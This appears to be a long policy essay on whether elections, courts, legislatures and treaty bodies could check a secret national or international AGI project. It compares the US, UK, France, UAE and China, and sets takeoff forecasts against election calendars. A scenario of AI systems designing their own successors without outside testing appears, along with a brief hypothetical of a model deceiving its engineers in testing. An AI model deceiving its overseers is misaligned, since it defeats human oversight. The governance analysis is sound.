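Roberts's argument is much weaker for auditors than for decision-makers, because auditors' reports are one of the few ways voters could find out about a classified project. A second-term president cannot stand for re-election in any case. A reasonable division would let the president dismiss the people who decide whether to train a model, but protect those who report on what happened. *Slaughter* leaves room for that division, although no court has yet approved it.

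### The removal of José Bustani

No single president can dismiss the head of an international body, but a powerful member state may be able to organise the votes to do so. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their stockpiles, as a 1993 treaty requires. Its members re-elected Bustani unanimously in 2000 for a term that ran until May 2005. In early 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove him.

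American officials accused Bustani of poor management and of acting without consulting the members. He says they wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, denies this and says Bustani was incompetent. The United States paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, so other members had reason to worry about its funding if he stayed.

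The voting rules helped the United States remove Bustani. In March 2002, a motion of no confidence failed in the 41-member Executive Council, where it needed the votes of two thirds of all members. The United States then called a special meeting of every member state, where the motion needed only two thirds of the votes cast for or against. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the states taking part had voted for it.

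Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The organisation argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its members. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected that argument and ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that the members cannot end it whenever they like. They would have needed a serious reason, such as grave misconduct, and a fair procedure. The tribunal found their complaints about Bustani too vague.

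The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded him his pay for the rest of the term, €50,000 for moral injury and his costs. It did not reinstate him, and a successor had by then held the office for a year. The inspectors general also won on the law without getting their jobs back. Cook and Perlmutter did better because courts kept them in office while their cases continued.

A treaty for an international AGI project could copy that part of *Cook* by keeping the director in post until a tribunal has ruled. It could also list the grounds for dismissal and require two thirds of all members to vote for it, so that an abstention would count in the director's favour. None of these rules would stop the largest contributor from threatening to withhold its money. In a coalition like Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", that contributor would also own most of the chips.

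## Are elections and other national checks quick enough for a fast takeoff?

American voters can remove a president only once every four years, while a president can dismiss an inspector general in an afternoon. Elections restrain a government because voters can remove it for what it has done, and because a government that expects this may behave more carefully from the start.

Voting a government out helps only if enough voters know what it did and the election comes while a successor could still change course. An election that is years away can still make leaders cautious, but only if they think voters will find out and they would mind losing. Suppose a president sees a one in five chance that a secret programme will become public before the vote, and thinks the news would cut the party's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The expected reduction is two points, which many presidents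 would accept for a lead over China in AGI.

A term limit weakens this caution further. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from winning another presidential election, so in 2028 voters can punish only his party's candidate. He may care about that candidate and his own reputation, but his job will not be at stake. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case found a similar effect among American governors between 1950 and 1986, with taxes and spending higher under Democratic governors who could not run again.

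### A secret decision in October 2027

Suppose that on 1 October 2027 a president secretly lets a national project use AI systems to design their own successors, with no outside testing. The next presidential election is 403 days later, on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office 74 days after that, on 20 January 2029. Suppose also that the first successor takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The project would finish its fourth successor in early September 2028, two months before the election. By the time a new president could reverse the decision, the project would have been acting on it for 477 days.

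If a newspaper uncovered the project in May 2028, the candidates could argue about it all summer, and the president might slow the project down to help their party. If the project stayed secret until the election, voters couldn't take it into account when choosing a candidate.

### Forecasts and the election calendar

Whether real events could follow such a timetable depends on when AI takes over AI research. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance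 that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main evidence is a report in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The group's forecasts still differ by more than a year, depending on the method. Its main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, puts the median arrival of the superhuman researcher in February 2027, while a projection from employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work puts it in mid-2028.

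Some forecasts are slower, including some by the same people. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. That scenario fitted the whole takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, into 2027. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

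Checks on power matter most during the months when a project could build a lead that nobody else can undo. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a project might build such a lead unless others check it quickly.

| Forecast | What happens when | Place in the American calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, main model fitted to METR's estimate | Superhuman AI researcher in February 2027 | A month after the new Congress meets and 21 months before the presidential election |
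| Lifland and colleagues, simpler projections | Superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028 | Between 16 and about 4 months before the election |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, 65% of the scenario's pace | Takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029 | Begins a year before the election and ends after the inauguration |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, more likely than not | Could fall just before or just after the election |
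| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Could come largely under the next president |

If the February 2027 date is right and the takeoff lasts a year, it would fall entirely between elections. If a superhuman researcher arrives in late 2027, a year-long takeoff would end close to polling day. In the 65% case, the takeoff would run through a campaign, a ten-week handover and the first months of a new administration, whose officials would still be learning what the project did. During the handover, an outgoing president would control the project with no further election to worry about. Only a date like Patel's would give voters a reasonable chance to consider AGI when choosing the president who would be in charge of it.

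These forecasts can change between elections. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR published the evidence behind the largest revision in its report on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections and so too late to inform voters.

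### What the midterms changed

The midterms on 3 November 2026 went badly for the president. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with runoffs pending for two Louisiana seats. They will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

Congress can use some of its powers without anyone else's consent. Stevenson (2026) explains in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and that the Senate can reject the president's nominees. A Senate majority could therefore refuse to confirm the head of an AGI project until it learned more about the project, although presidents often fill such posts with acting officials. Gioino (2026) points out in *‘Lawyer up’* that subpoenas also apply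 to private companies, and that the House can refuse to pass the president's spending bills. The power to subpoena companies matters most while private laboratories do the research.

Passing a law to limit a project is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 30 Republican representatives. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress whom Stevenson quotes, thinks such coalitions are no longer inconceivable, especially for bills that take power back from the president.

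The incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, Robert Garcia, has threatened officials with subpoenas on "day one". But the targets Gioino lists are mainly the Trump family's businesses, corruption and immigration enforcement. The stated priorities of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, are Medicaid, health insurance subsidies, tariffs and the war with Iran. A committee could add AI to its list in a day, but only if someone on it wanted to.

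Officials can also resist subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after a long court fight and after the president he had served had left office. A company has weaker grounds for refusing than a White House lawyer, so it would probably hand over documents sooner, unless the government classified them first.

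### How long secret programmes escaped limits

The table below gives dates for five secret American programmes. "First exposure" is the first substantial public account, even if officials did not confirm it. "First binding limit" is the first publicly announced law or order that restricted the practice.

| Programme | Start | First exposure | First binding limit | Start to exposure | Start to limit |
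|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | August 1945 | August 1946: a law transfers it to civilians | 36 months | 48 months |
| COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign to disrupt political groups | August 1956 | March 1971 | March 1976: the attorney general issues rules for FBI investigations | 175 months | 235 months |
| Warrantless wiretapping after the September 2001 attacks | October 2001 | December 2005 | January 2007: a surveillance court takes over its supervision | 50 months | 63 months |
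| CIA detention and interrogation | September 2001 | December 2002 | December 2005: a law bans cruel treatment | 15 months | 51 months |
| Bulk collection of telephone records | October 2001 | May 2006 | February 2014: searches need a judge's approval | 55 months | 148 months |

The median delay was 50 months to exposure and 63 months to a binding limit. None of the five programmes faced such a limit in under four years. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts 12 months, or about 18 at 65% of that pace. Even the quickest of these limits would have come well over two years after the slower takeoff ended.

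Exposing a project on its first day might not be enough either, because in these cases limits came 12 to 93 months after exposure. If the secret project in the October 2027 example took 15 months to come to light, as the CIA's prisons did, the news would break in January 2029, two months after the election.

Voters re-elected President Bush in November 2004 without knowing about the wiretapping, although *The New York Times* already had the story. An election did eventually affect the CIA's prisons. The 2005 law banned cruel treatment but left the prisons open, and President Obama ordered them closed in January 2009, two days after he took office and 88 months after Bush authorised the detentions.

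Five cases are a small, non-random sample. The table leaves out programmes that nobody has discovered, and including them would lengthen the delays. It also leaves out ideas that officials dropped because they feared a leak, and programmes that were never very secret, such as Total Information Awareness, a plan the Defense Department began in 2002 to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. Newspapers attacked it that November. Congress restricted it three months later and cut off its funding in September 2003. Parts of the work continued in secret elsewhere, but the public programme ended in under two years because critics knew about it while it was still small.

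### Removing a government in days

In a parliamentary system, the legislature can remove the government through a vote of no confidence. In Spain, the opposition filed a no-confidence motion against Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy on 25 May 2018, after a court convicted former officials from his party on corruption charges. Parliament passed it on 1 June, and Pedro Sánchez replaced Rajoy the next day, eight days after the filing. Spain requires such a motion to name a successor, so Sánchez could take office without an election.

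Congress has no comparable power. The House can impeach a president quickly, as it did in January 2021, a week after the attack on the Capitol. But removal requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has never convicted a president. Removal also requires a charge of serious wrongdoing, whereas a parliament can dismiss a prime minister just for bad judgement about AGI.

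Confidence votes are quick, but they often fail to bring down a government because the governing party usually has a majority and its members would risk their own seats by voting against it. Only one British government since 1945 has fallen this way, James Callaghan's in March 1979, by 311 votes to 310. A party can also replace its own leader, which may take weeks. A confidence vote can remove the delay between exposure and a response, but it can't shorten the years before exposure.

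### Elections in wartime

A race to AGI could coincide with a war, or governments could treat it as one. The United States held presidential elections during the Civil War in 1864 and the Second World War in 1944. Abraham Lincoln wrote privately in August 1864 that he would probably lose, and held the election anyway. A later president would have little legal room to postpone or cancel an election, because Congress sets the date by law and the Constitution ends the president's term on 20 January even if no election has taken place.

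The 1944 election is less encouraging about what voters knew, because they re-elected Roosevelt nine months before the bombing of Hiroshima without having heard of the Manhattan Project. His opponent, Thomas Dewey, had learned that the United States had broken Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor, and could have used this to attack Roosevelt's handling of the Japanese threat. General Marshall asked him to keep quiet because the Japanese were still using some of the codes, and Dewey agreed. Dewey's reasons were honourable, but voters could not judge a decision that both candidates had kept from them.

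Britain postponed its general election until July 1945. The Parliament elected in November 1935 should have lasted no more than five years, but it extended its own life every year from 1940 to 1944. Members could still remove a prime minister. In May 1940 Neville Chamberlain won a vote on the failed campaign in Norway, but so many on his own side failed to support him that he resigned two days later. Churchill faced a motion of censure in July 1942 and defeated it by 475 votes to 25.

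Ukrainian law forbids national elections under martial law, which began with Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine therefore did not hold the parliamentary election due in October 2023 or the presidential election due in March 2024. A fair vote would have been extremely difficult under bombardment, with millions of citizens abroad or under occupation. A government that felt threatened by another country's AGI project would have a much weaker case for postponing an election, but in a parliamentary system it might need only a legislative majority to attempt it.

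### Is there more time than the table suggests?

Before a takeoff begins, Congress could pass a law requiring outside approval once AI does most of a laboratory's research. The limit would apply on the day the laboratory reached that point. The delays in the table would matter little if the rule was already in force and the project had to prove that it was complying. But the law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and many legislators do not yet believe they have to hurry.

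Financial markets react faster than legislatures. President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025 and suspended many of them a week later, after investors sold off government bonds. The Supreme Court did not rule against the tariffs until February 2026. If the government openly seized an AI laboratory, share prices and borrowing costs would respond within hours. They might also respond to a secret project if investors noticed unexplained orders for chips or electricity. But investors care about returns, and they might expect high returns from an AGI project without proper safeguards.

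Takeoff may also be slower than the November forecast implies. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about how quickly AI would then master other kinds of work. If progress in that other work depends on collecting data from the outside world, faster research may not help much. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration.

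Tadepalli also questions how much AI speeds up researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. A survey asked OpenAI researchers how much computing power or staff they would trade for such models, and their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

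Those objections weaken the case for superintelligence in 2027, but they don't establish a later date. Recent experience also gives some reason to distrust slow forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, had underestimated progress the most. A sensible legislature would prepare for a takeoff before the 2028 election without assuming it will happen.

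Forethought also considers it possible that bottlenecks will hold AI back, in which case competitors may catch up and existing governments may cope. A five-year takeoff would include at least one presidential election and one midterm. But in three of the five cases, a limit took longer than that to arrive, so more time would help only if someone found out about the project sooner.

### Would a treaty body be faster?

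An international project could take years to get any checks. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's founding treaty took effect 43 months later, in July 1957. If a treaty proposed in December 2026 took as long, it would take effect in July 2030, after most of the dates in the forecasts above. Forethought suggests a one-month halt for drafting treaties, which would be very short by this standard.

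Existing international bodies can act quickly when their members agree. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause the day after the September 2001 attacks. When members disagree, these bodies can be as slow as Congress. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant. The United Nations Security Council took 47 months, until July 2006, to make its first binding demand that Iran stop enrichment, and Iran ignored the demand.

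But if several governments ran a project together and had officials working inside it from the start, they might not need anyone to expose it. That would avoid the longest delay in most of the American cases. The voting rule would determine what the governments could do with their knowledge. As with an American licensing commission, a slow or divided board would let the project continue unless each major training run needed the board's consent.

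Members would also hold elections at different times. With ten members on four-year cycles spread evenly, one would vote about every five months. That would give some government a new reason to question the project even during a short takeoff, though a small member's election would change little if the country that owned the chips could outvote it.

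## How would the checks differ if another state won?

How reliable the domestic checks on a national AGI project are depends on which nation runs it. In China, the main rival to the United States, the leader would face no competitive election and no court able to halt the project. Among other possible contenders, Britain and France have strong AI researchers and long experience of secret state programmes, and the United Arab Emirates is building some of the world's largest data centres. A British prime minister can lose office within days, but one began building an atomic bomb without telling most of his cabinet.

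### How the five governments score

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, rates countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. The index combines the quality of elections with a "liberal component", which covers checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator for a country. The scores below describe the situation on 31 December 2025 and come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

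| Country | Liberal democracy | Rank among 179 countries | Liberal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 | 0.94 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 | 0.90 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.75 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 155 | 0.26 |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 0.14 |

The liberal component includes separate indices for legislative and judicial constraints. The legislative index covers whether the legislature and other watchdogs question and investigate the executive. The judicial index covers whether the executive respects the constitution and obeys court rulings, and whether judges can act independently (V-Dem, *Judicial constraints on the executive index*, 2015). The United States scored 0.61 for legislative constraints and 0.84 for judicial ones. For the other four countries, the liberal component is a reasonable guide to both, though it also reflects civil liberties.

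These ratings cover a government's general conduct. A country can score well and still hide a weapons programme from its parliament for years, as Britain did.

### China

The Communist Party controls every institution that might check a Chinese AGI project. Party committees oversee judges, prosecutors and the police, and in 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Citizens can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but the law bars suits over "acts of state" in defence and foreign affairs. The army answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Party's propaganda department supervises the press.

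The National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies, meets in full for a week or two each year, and has never voted down a bill the leadership put before it. Its strongest protest against a large state project came in April 1992, over the Three Gorges Dam. The government built the dam even though only 1,767 deputies voted for it, with 177 against and 664 abstaining.

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective that May. The law puts secrecy work under the Party's leadership and restricts foreign travel by people who know secrets, including for a period after they leave their posts. It also tells government bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if leaked. An official could easily apply that label to a failed safety test.

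Some restraints exist inside the system. The Party's discipline inspectors punished about 889,000 people in 2024, and a state commission that works alongside them can detain suspects for months without access to a lawyer. They could examine an AGI project's accounts and remove a corrupt or reckless director. But they report to the Party leadership, so they do not constrain the person at the top.

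Ministries, provinces and companies also bargain over policy. *Policy Making in China* (Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, 1988) describes how agencies of similar rank could hold up each other's plans for large energy projects. AI policy involves some of the same bargaining. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed strict rules for generative AI, and after objections from companies and academics it issued milder ones in July. The final rules exempt systems that developers do not offer to the public, which would presumably include a secret AGI project. But companies have little protection once the leadership turns against them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start.

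The last restraint is the rest of the Party elite. Senior figures forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, although Deng Xiaoping, who held the real power, approved both removals. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and later leaders generally followed informal rules on retirement and succession. In March 2018 the Congress abolished the term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi's more powerful posts, as head of the Party and the army, had no such limit, so the vote mattered mostly as a sign that he did not intend to leave.

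The American political scientist Susan Shirk called this a return to "personalistic rule" in a 2018 article. In *Overreach* (2022) she argues that officials now compete to show loyalty by carrying out Xi's policies to excess, and that few dare to bring him bad news. The historian Joseph Torigian doubts that the earlier restraints were ever that strong. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) he finds that the Soviet and Chinese succession struggles after Stalin and Mao were decided by personal prestige, damaging information about rivals and control of the security forces, much more than by rules or votes. If Torigian is right, Xi had fewer institutions to dismantle, and Chinese leaders had less protection from each other all along.

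Since then, Xi has removed most of the high command. The Party expelled two former defence ministers in June 2024 and nine senior officers in October 2025, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Xi and one general from the seven-man commission formed in October 2022.

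Observers disagree about whether the purges show that Xi can remove anyone or that he cannot trust the people he promoted. Either way, a general who thought an AGI system was unsafe would have good reason to keep quiet.

The Chinese public can sometimes force a change. In late November 2022, people in many cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within two weeks. But everyone could see the lockdowns, and the virus was already getting out of control. Protesters would have much less visible evidence of what a secret AGI project was doing.

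### The United Kingdom

British ministers still use the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch, to deploy troops and conduct foreign policy without an Act of Parliament. Courts have been willing to review most uses of it since 1984, but in the case that established this, they accepted the government's national security argument. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted against air strikes on Syria by 285 to 272, and David Cameron respected the result, although no law obliged him to. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes there without first seeking the Commons' approval.

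Parliament has to approve spending, but this did little to reveal work on the first British atomic bomb. Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided to build it at a secret meeting on 8 January 1947. Attlee left two senior ministers out of the meeting who had objected to the cost of an earlier nuclear proposal. Parliament first heard about atomic weapons work on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned it in one sentence of an answer and refused to add anything. When Winston Churchill returned to power in October 1951, he was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million without Parliament's knowledge. Britain tested the bomb a year later.

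The Chevaline programme stayed secret for longer. It upgraded the Polaris missile to get British warheads past the defences around Moscow. Officials estimated the cost at £175 million in 1972. When the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons about the programme on 24 January 1980, the cost had reached about £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Governments of both main parties had kept the programme secret through three general elections. In 1982 the Commons' Public Accounts Committee criticised the Ministry of Defence for not disclosing the cost, but the upgraded missile was entering service that year.

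Britain now has a permanent overseer for secret work, the Intelligence and Security Committee, which Parliament created in 1994 and strengthened in 2013. The prime minister nominates its nine members and Parliament appoints them. The committee can demand information from the intelligence agencies, but ministers can withhold some of it. It normally may not examine ongoing operations, and an AGI project in the Ministry of Defence might lie outside its remit.

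The prime minister also sees the committee's reports before publication and can remove sensitive passages. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a finished report on Russian interference in British politics. He cleared it the day after the December general election, and the public first read it in July 2020.

British courts are more open than American ones to cases that depend on secrets. Since 2013 a judge in a civil case has been able to hold closed hearings, where the government presents secret evidence to the judge and to a security-cleared "special advocate". The advocate argues for the party excluded from the hearing but normally can't discuss the evidence with them. This is unfair to the excluded party, but the judge can at least rule on evidence that the American state secrets privilege would remove from the case.

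A separate tribunal hears complaints about the British intelligence agencies and can decide legal questions on assumed facts. So a journalist who suspected that an AGI project was using private emails could ask whether this was lawful without first proving that the agencies had collected the journalist's own. In February 2015, after Snowden's leaks, the tribunal found that the rules under which British intelligence received American surveillance data had been unlawful until December 2014, when the government disclosed more about them.

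If members of Parliament did find out about a reckless project, they could hold a confidence vote, or the governing party could force out its leader. The Conservatives did this to Liz Truss in October 2022, within seven weeks of her taking office. The House of Lords offers less protection because, according to Democracy Web, it can send a bill back but cannot block it permanently. A government with a loyal majority could therefore change the law to suit its project, and British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

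### France

France scores highest of the five, but it gives one person more control over defence than Britain does. The president commands the armed forces and alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Parliament can dismiss the prime minister, as it did in December 2024 and again in September 2025, but the president stays in office. Removing a president requires two thirds of the members of both chambers to find a serious breach of duty, which has never happened.

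Even a parliament that often topples governments may not stop a weapons programme. France had more than twenty governments between 1946 and 1958, and secret work towards a bomb continued under the last several of them. In April 1958, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test, and the National Assembly brought him down the same month. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, under Charles de Gaulle.

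A French judge who needs a classified document must ask the responsible minister to release it. An independent commission gives an opinion, but the minister decides. Parliament has an intelligence delegation of four members from each chamber. The Sustainable Governance Indicators report *Horizontal Accountability* finds that executive powers often escape parliamentary scrutiny and that parliament has no substantial research unit of its own. A legislature without its own experts would struggle to question the engineers of an AGI project.

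Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures circumstances require. It applies when a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments has interrupted the normal working of government. The president must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, but does not need their consent. De Gaulle is the only president to have used it, after four generals seized power in Algiers in April 1961. The generals gave up within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. The highest administrative court later held that it could not review his decision to invoke them.

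A 2008 reform limited the French president's emergency powers under Article 16. After 30 days, the head of either chamber, or 60 members of one, can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for using them still apply. After 60 days the Council must examine the question without being asked, but it can only publish an opinion. Those deadlines are fairly quick by constitutional standards, but a president who used Article 16 to take over a laboratory could copy a great deal in the first month.

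### The United Arab Emirates

The hereditary rulers of the UAE's seven emirates choose the president from among themselves, and they have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi. The rulers appoint half of the Federal National Council's 40 members, and voters whom the rulers have selected elect the rest. The council can discuss and suggest changes to bills, but it cannot block them. There are no political parties. In 2011, 133 people petitioned for a fully elected council with real legislative power. Several of them were among the 94 people whom the government tried in 2013 for allegedly plotting against it.

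Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the brother of the UAE's president, is the national security adviser and chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. If G42 built AGI, one family would run the company, the security services that wanted to use the system and the state that was supposed to regulate it. The main restraint would be agreement within the family, and perhaps among the rulers of the seven emirates, and outsiders know very little about how these people reach agreement.

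The Emirates faces one strong check from abroad, which is its need for American chips. In May 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, and the US Commerce Department can attach conditions to the chips' export licences or refuse new ones. That gives Washington more influence over an Emirati project than ordinary Emirati citizens have. But Washington would use that influence to serve American interests, and chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working for a while without a new licence.

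### What happens once the secret is out

The table applies the four questions to a secret AGI project in each country.

| Country | Who learns of it? | Who may judge it? | Who can stop it or punish its leaders? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A few members of Congress | Committees, and courts if someone can bring a case | Congress, courts, and voters at elections | Weeks for some court orders, often years for a law |
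| United Kingdom | A few ministers, and perhaps the intelligence committee | The committee, courts in closed session, the Commons once it knows | A Commons majority or the governing party | Days or weeks |
| France | The president and a few ministers | The intelligence delegation, and courts if the minister releases evidence | Parliament can remove the prime minister, but hardly ever the president | Days for the prime minister, up to five years for the president |
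| United Arab Emirates | The ruling family and perhaps American suppliers | The ruling family | The ruling family, or Washington by withholding chips | At once if the family agrees, probably months through chip licences |
| China | Top leaders and their security officials | The Party leadership | Xi, or in theory his senior colleagues | At once if Xi wants it, otherwise unpredictable |

In all five countries, the government largely controls who hears of the project first. The main difference is that in the three democracies, unlike the other two, a judge, an opposition party or a newspaper can then use the information without the leader's permission.

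### Are American checks eroding?

Nord and colleagues report that the United States' liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 during 2025, the largest one-year drop in a record that goes back to 1789. Its score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, and its score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. They argue that Congress gave up much of its role. Congress passed 49 laws that year, most of them minor, while President Trump signed 225 executive orders. He also cancelled or redirected money that Congress had voted for, and Congress rarely investigated him.

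Other assessments also show a decline. The *U.S. Democracy Meter Scoring Rubric* (2026) from the Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, lowers the score for constraints on the executive from 3 to 1 out of 4, and for Congress's independence from 4 to 2 out of 5. Pew Research Center compared three evaluations of American democracy, including V-Dem's, and found notable declines in all three in 2025.

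These scores depend on experts' opinions, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that experts might be growing more pessimistic without democracy getting worse, since more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline. Their study came before Trump's second term. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators also published a commentary alongside the 2026 report, criticising its "inflated language" and calling some of its conclusions overstated. But they mainly object to its claims about global trends, and they describe the American fall as the year's "big story". V-Dem's range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 estimate.

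Since the experts' cut-off date, the Supreme Court has ruled against Trump over tariffs and Lisa Cook, and Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. The legislative score largely reflects what Congress chose to do, so it could recover quickly if Congress behaves differently.

Other losses will be harder to reverse. An election cannot restore the protection from dismissal that regulators lost in *Slaughter*, and a new Congress would have to rebuild the watchdog offices that the president emptied. The checks that weakened most in 2025 were also the ones that would be most needed on a secret AGI project, because inspectors and committees can ask about a programme before the public has heard of it.

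### Who is likely to get there first?

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In 2025 it found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had counted, and China about 15%. No British, French or Emirati company is close to the leading companies in either country. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American.

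Public models are an imperfect guide, because laboratories in both countries may have stronger ones that they have not released. Some of China's progress may also come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation helps a follower keep up but is less useful for taking the lead. But Chinese companies have kept the gap to months with far fewer advanced chips, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell them a more powerful chip, the H200. Stealing an American model's weights could also close the gap in a day.

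A rough calculation can combine each country's chance of winning with the quality of its domestic checks. It assumes that only the United States and China can win, and that the United States has a 90% chance. The average of the two countries' Liberal Democracy scores, weighted by their chances of winning, is 0.68 with the American score for 2024 and 0.52 with the score for 2025. With the 2024 score and a 30% chance for China instead of 10%, the average would be 0.54. The American decline in 2025 therefore lowered the average slightly more than tripling China's chance would have. The index wasn't designed for this purpose and doesn't measure control over secret programmes, so the calculation can only suggest that both factors matter.

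Supporters of an American national project can fairly argue that China would face much weaker domestic checks if it won. Even after its score fell, the United States has 0.75 on the liberal component, compared with China's 0.14. But this argument only addresses which state should win if one state must. As the race gets closer, an American president has more reason to classify the project and rush it past Congress and the courts, which would weaken the checks that make an American victory preferable.

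An international project would add most to existing checks if China belonged to it. Foreign officials inside the project could then demand information from Beijing that no Chinese court or legislature could obtain. A coalition of the United States, Britain and France would add less, since each member already has some domestic checks. But an American project would gain partners whose courts and parliaments the president does not control.

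## To whom does an international body answer?

An international body usually answers to a board of delegates from its member governments. Each member's courts and parliament have authority over their own government, but not over the body that the governments set up together. Citizens can influence the body only through many intermediaries, and they normally can't sue it.

### From a voter to a training run

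Suppose ten democracies run an AGI project together, and its engineers find in testing that a new model deceives them. A Dutch voter would want to know, and might want the project to stop. Her wishes have to pass through five links to reach the engineers, and news of the test has to pass back through the same five to reach her.

1. The voter elects a parliament. Her one vote every few years has to cover every issue, and no party can campaign on a secret test result.
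2. Parliament supervises the government. It usually sees a treaty only after ministers have negotiated it, when it can accept or reject the text but not change it.
3. The government instructs a delegate. Unless parliament has imposed a binding mandate, the delegate has room to compromise, and the ministry learns what happened mainly from the delegate's own reports.
4. The delegate sits on a governing board, where other members can outvote the Netherlands. Small countries may even have to share a delegate. On the World Bank's board of 25, one director represents more than 20 African countries and must cast all their votes the same way.
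5. The board supervises the secretariat, the permanent staff who run the body. The staff write the papers the board reads, and they know far more about the model than the delegates do.

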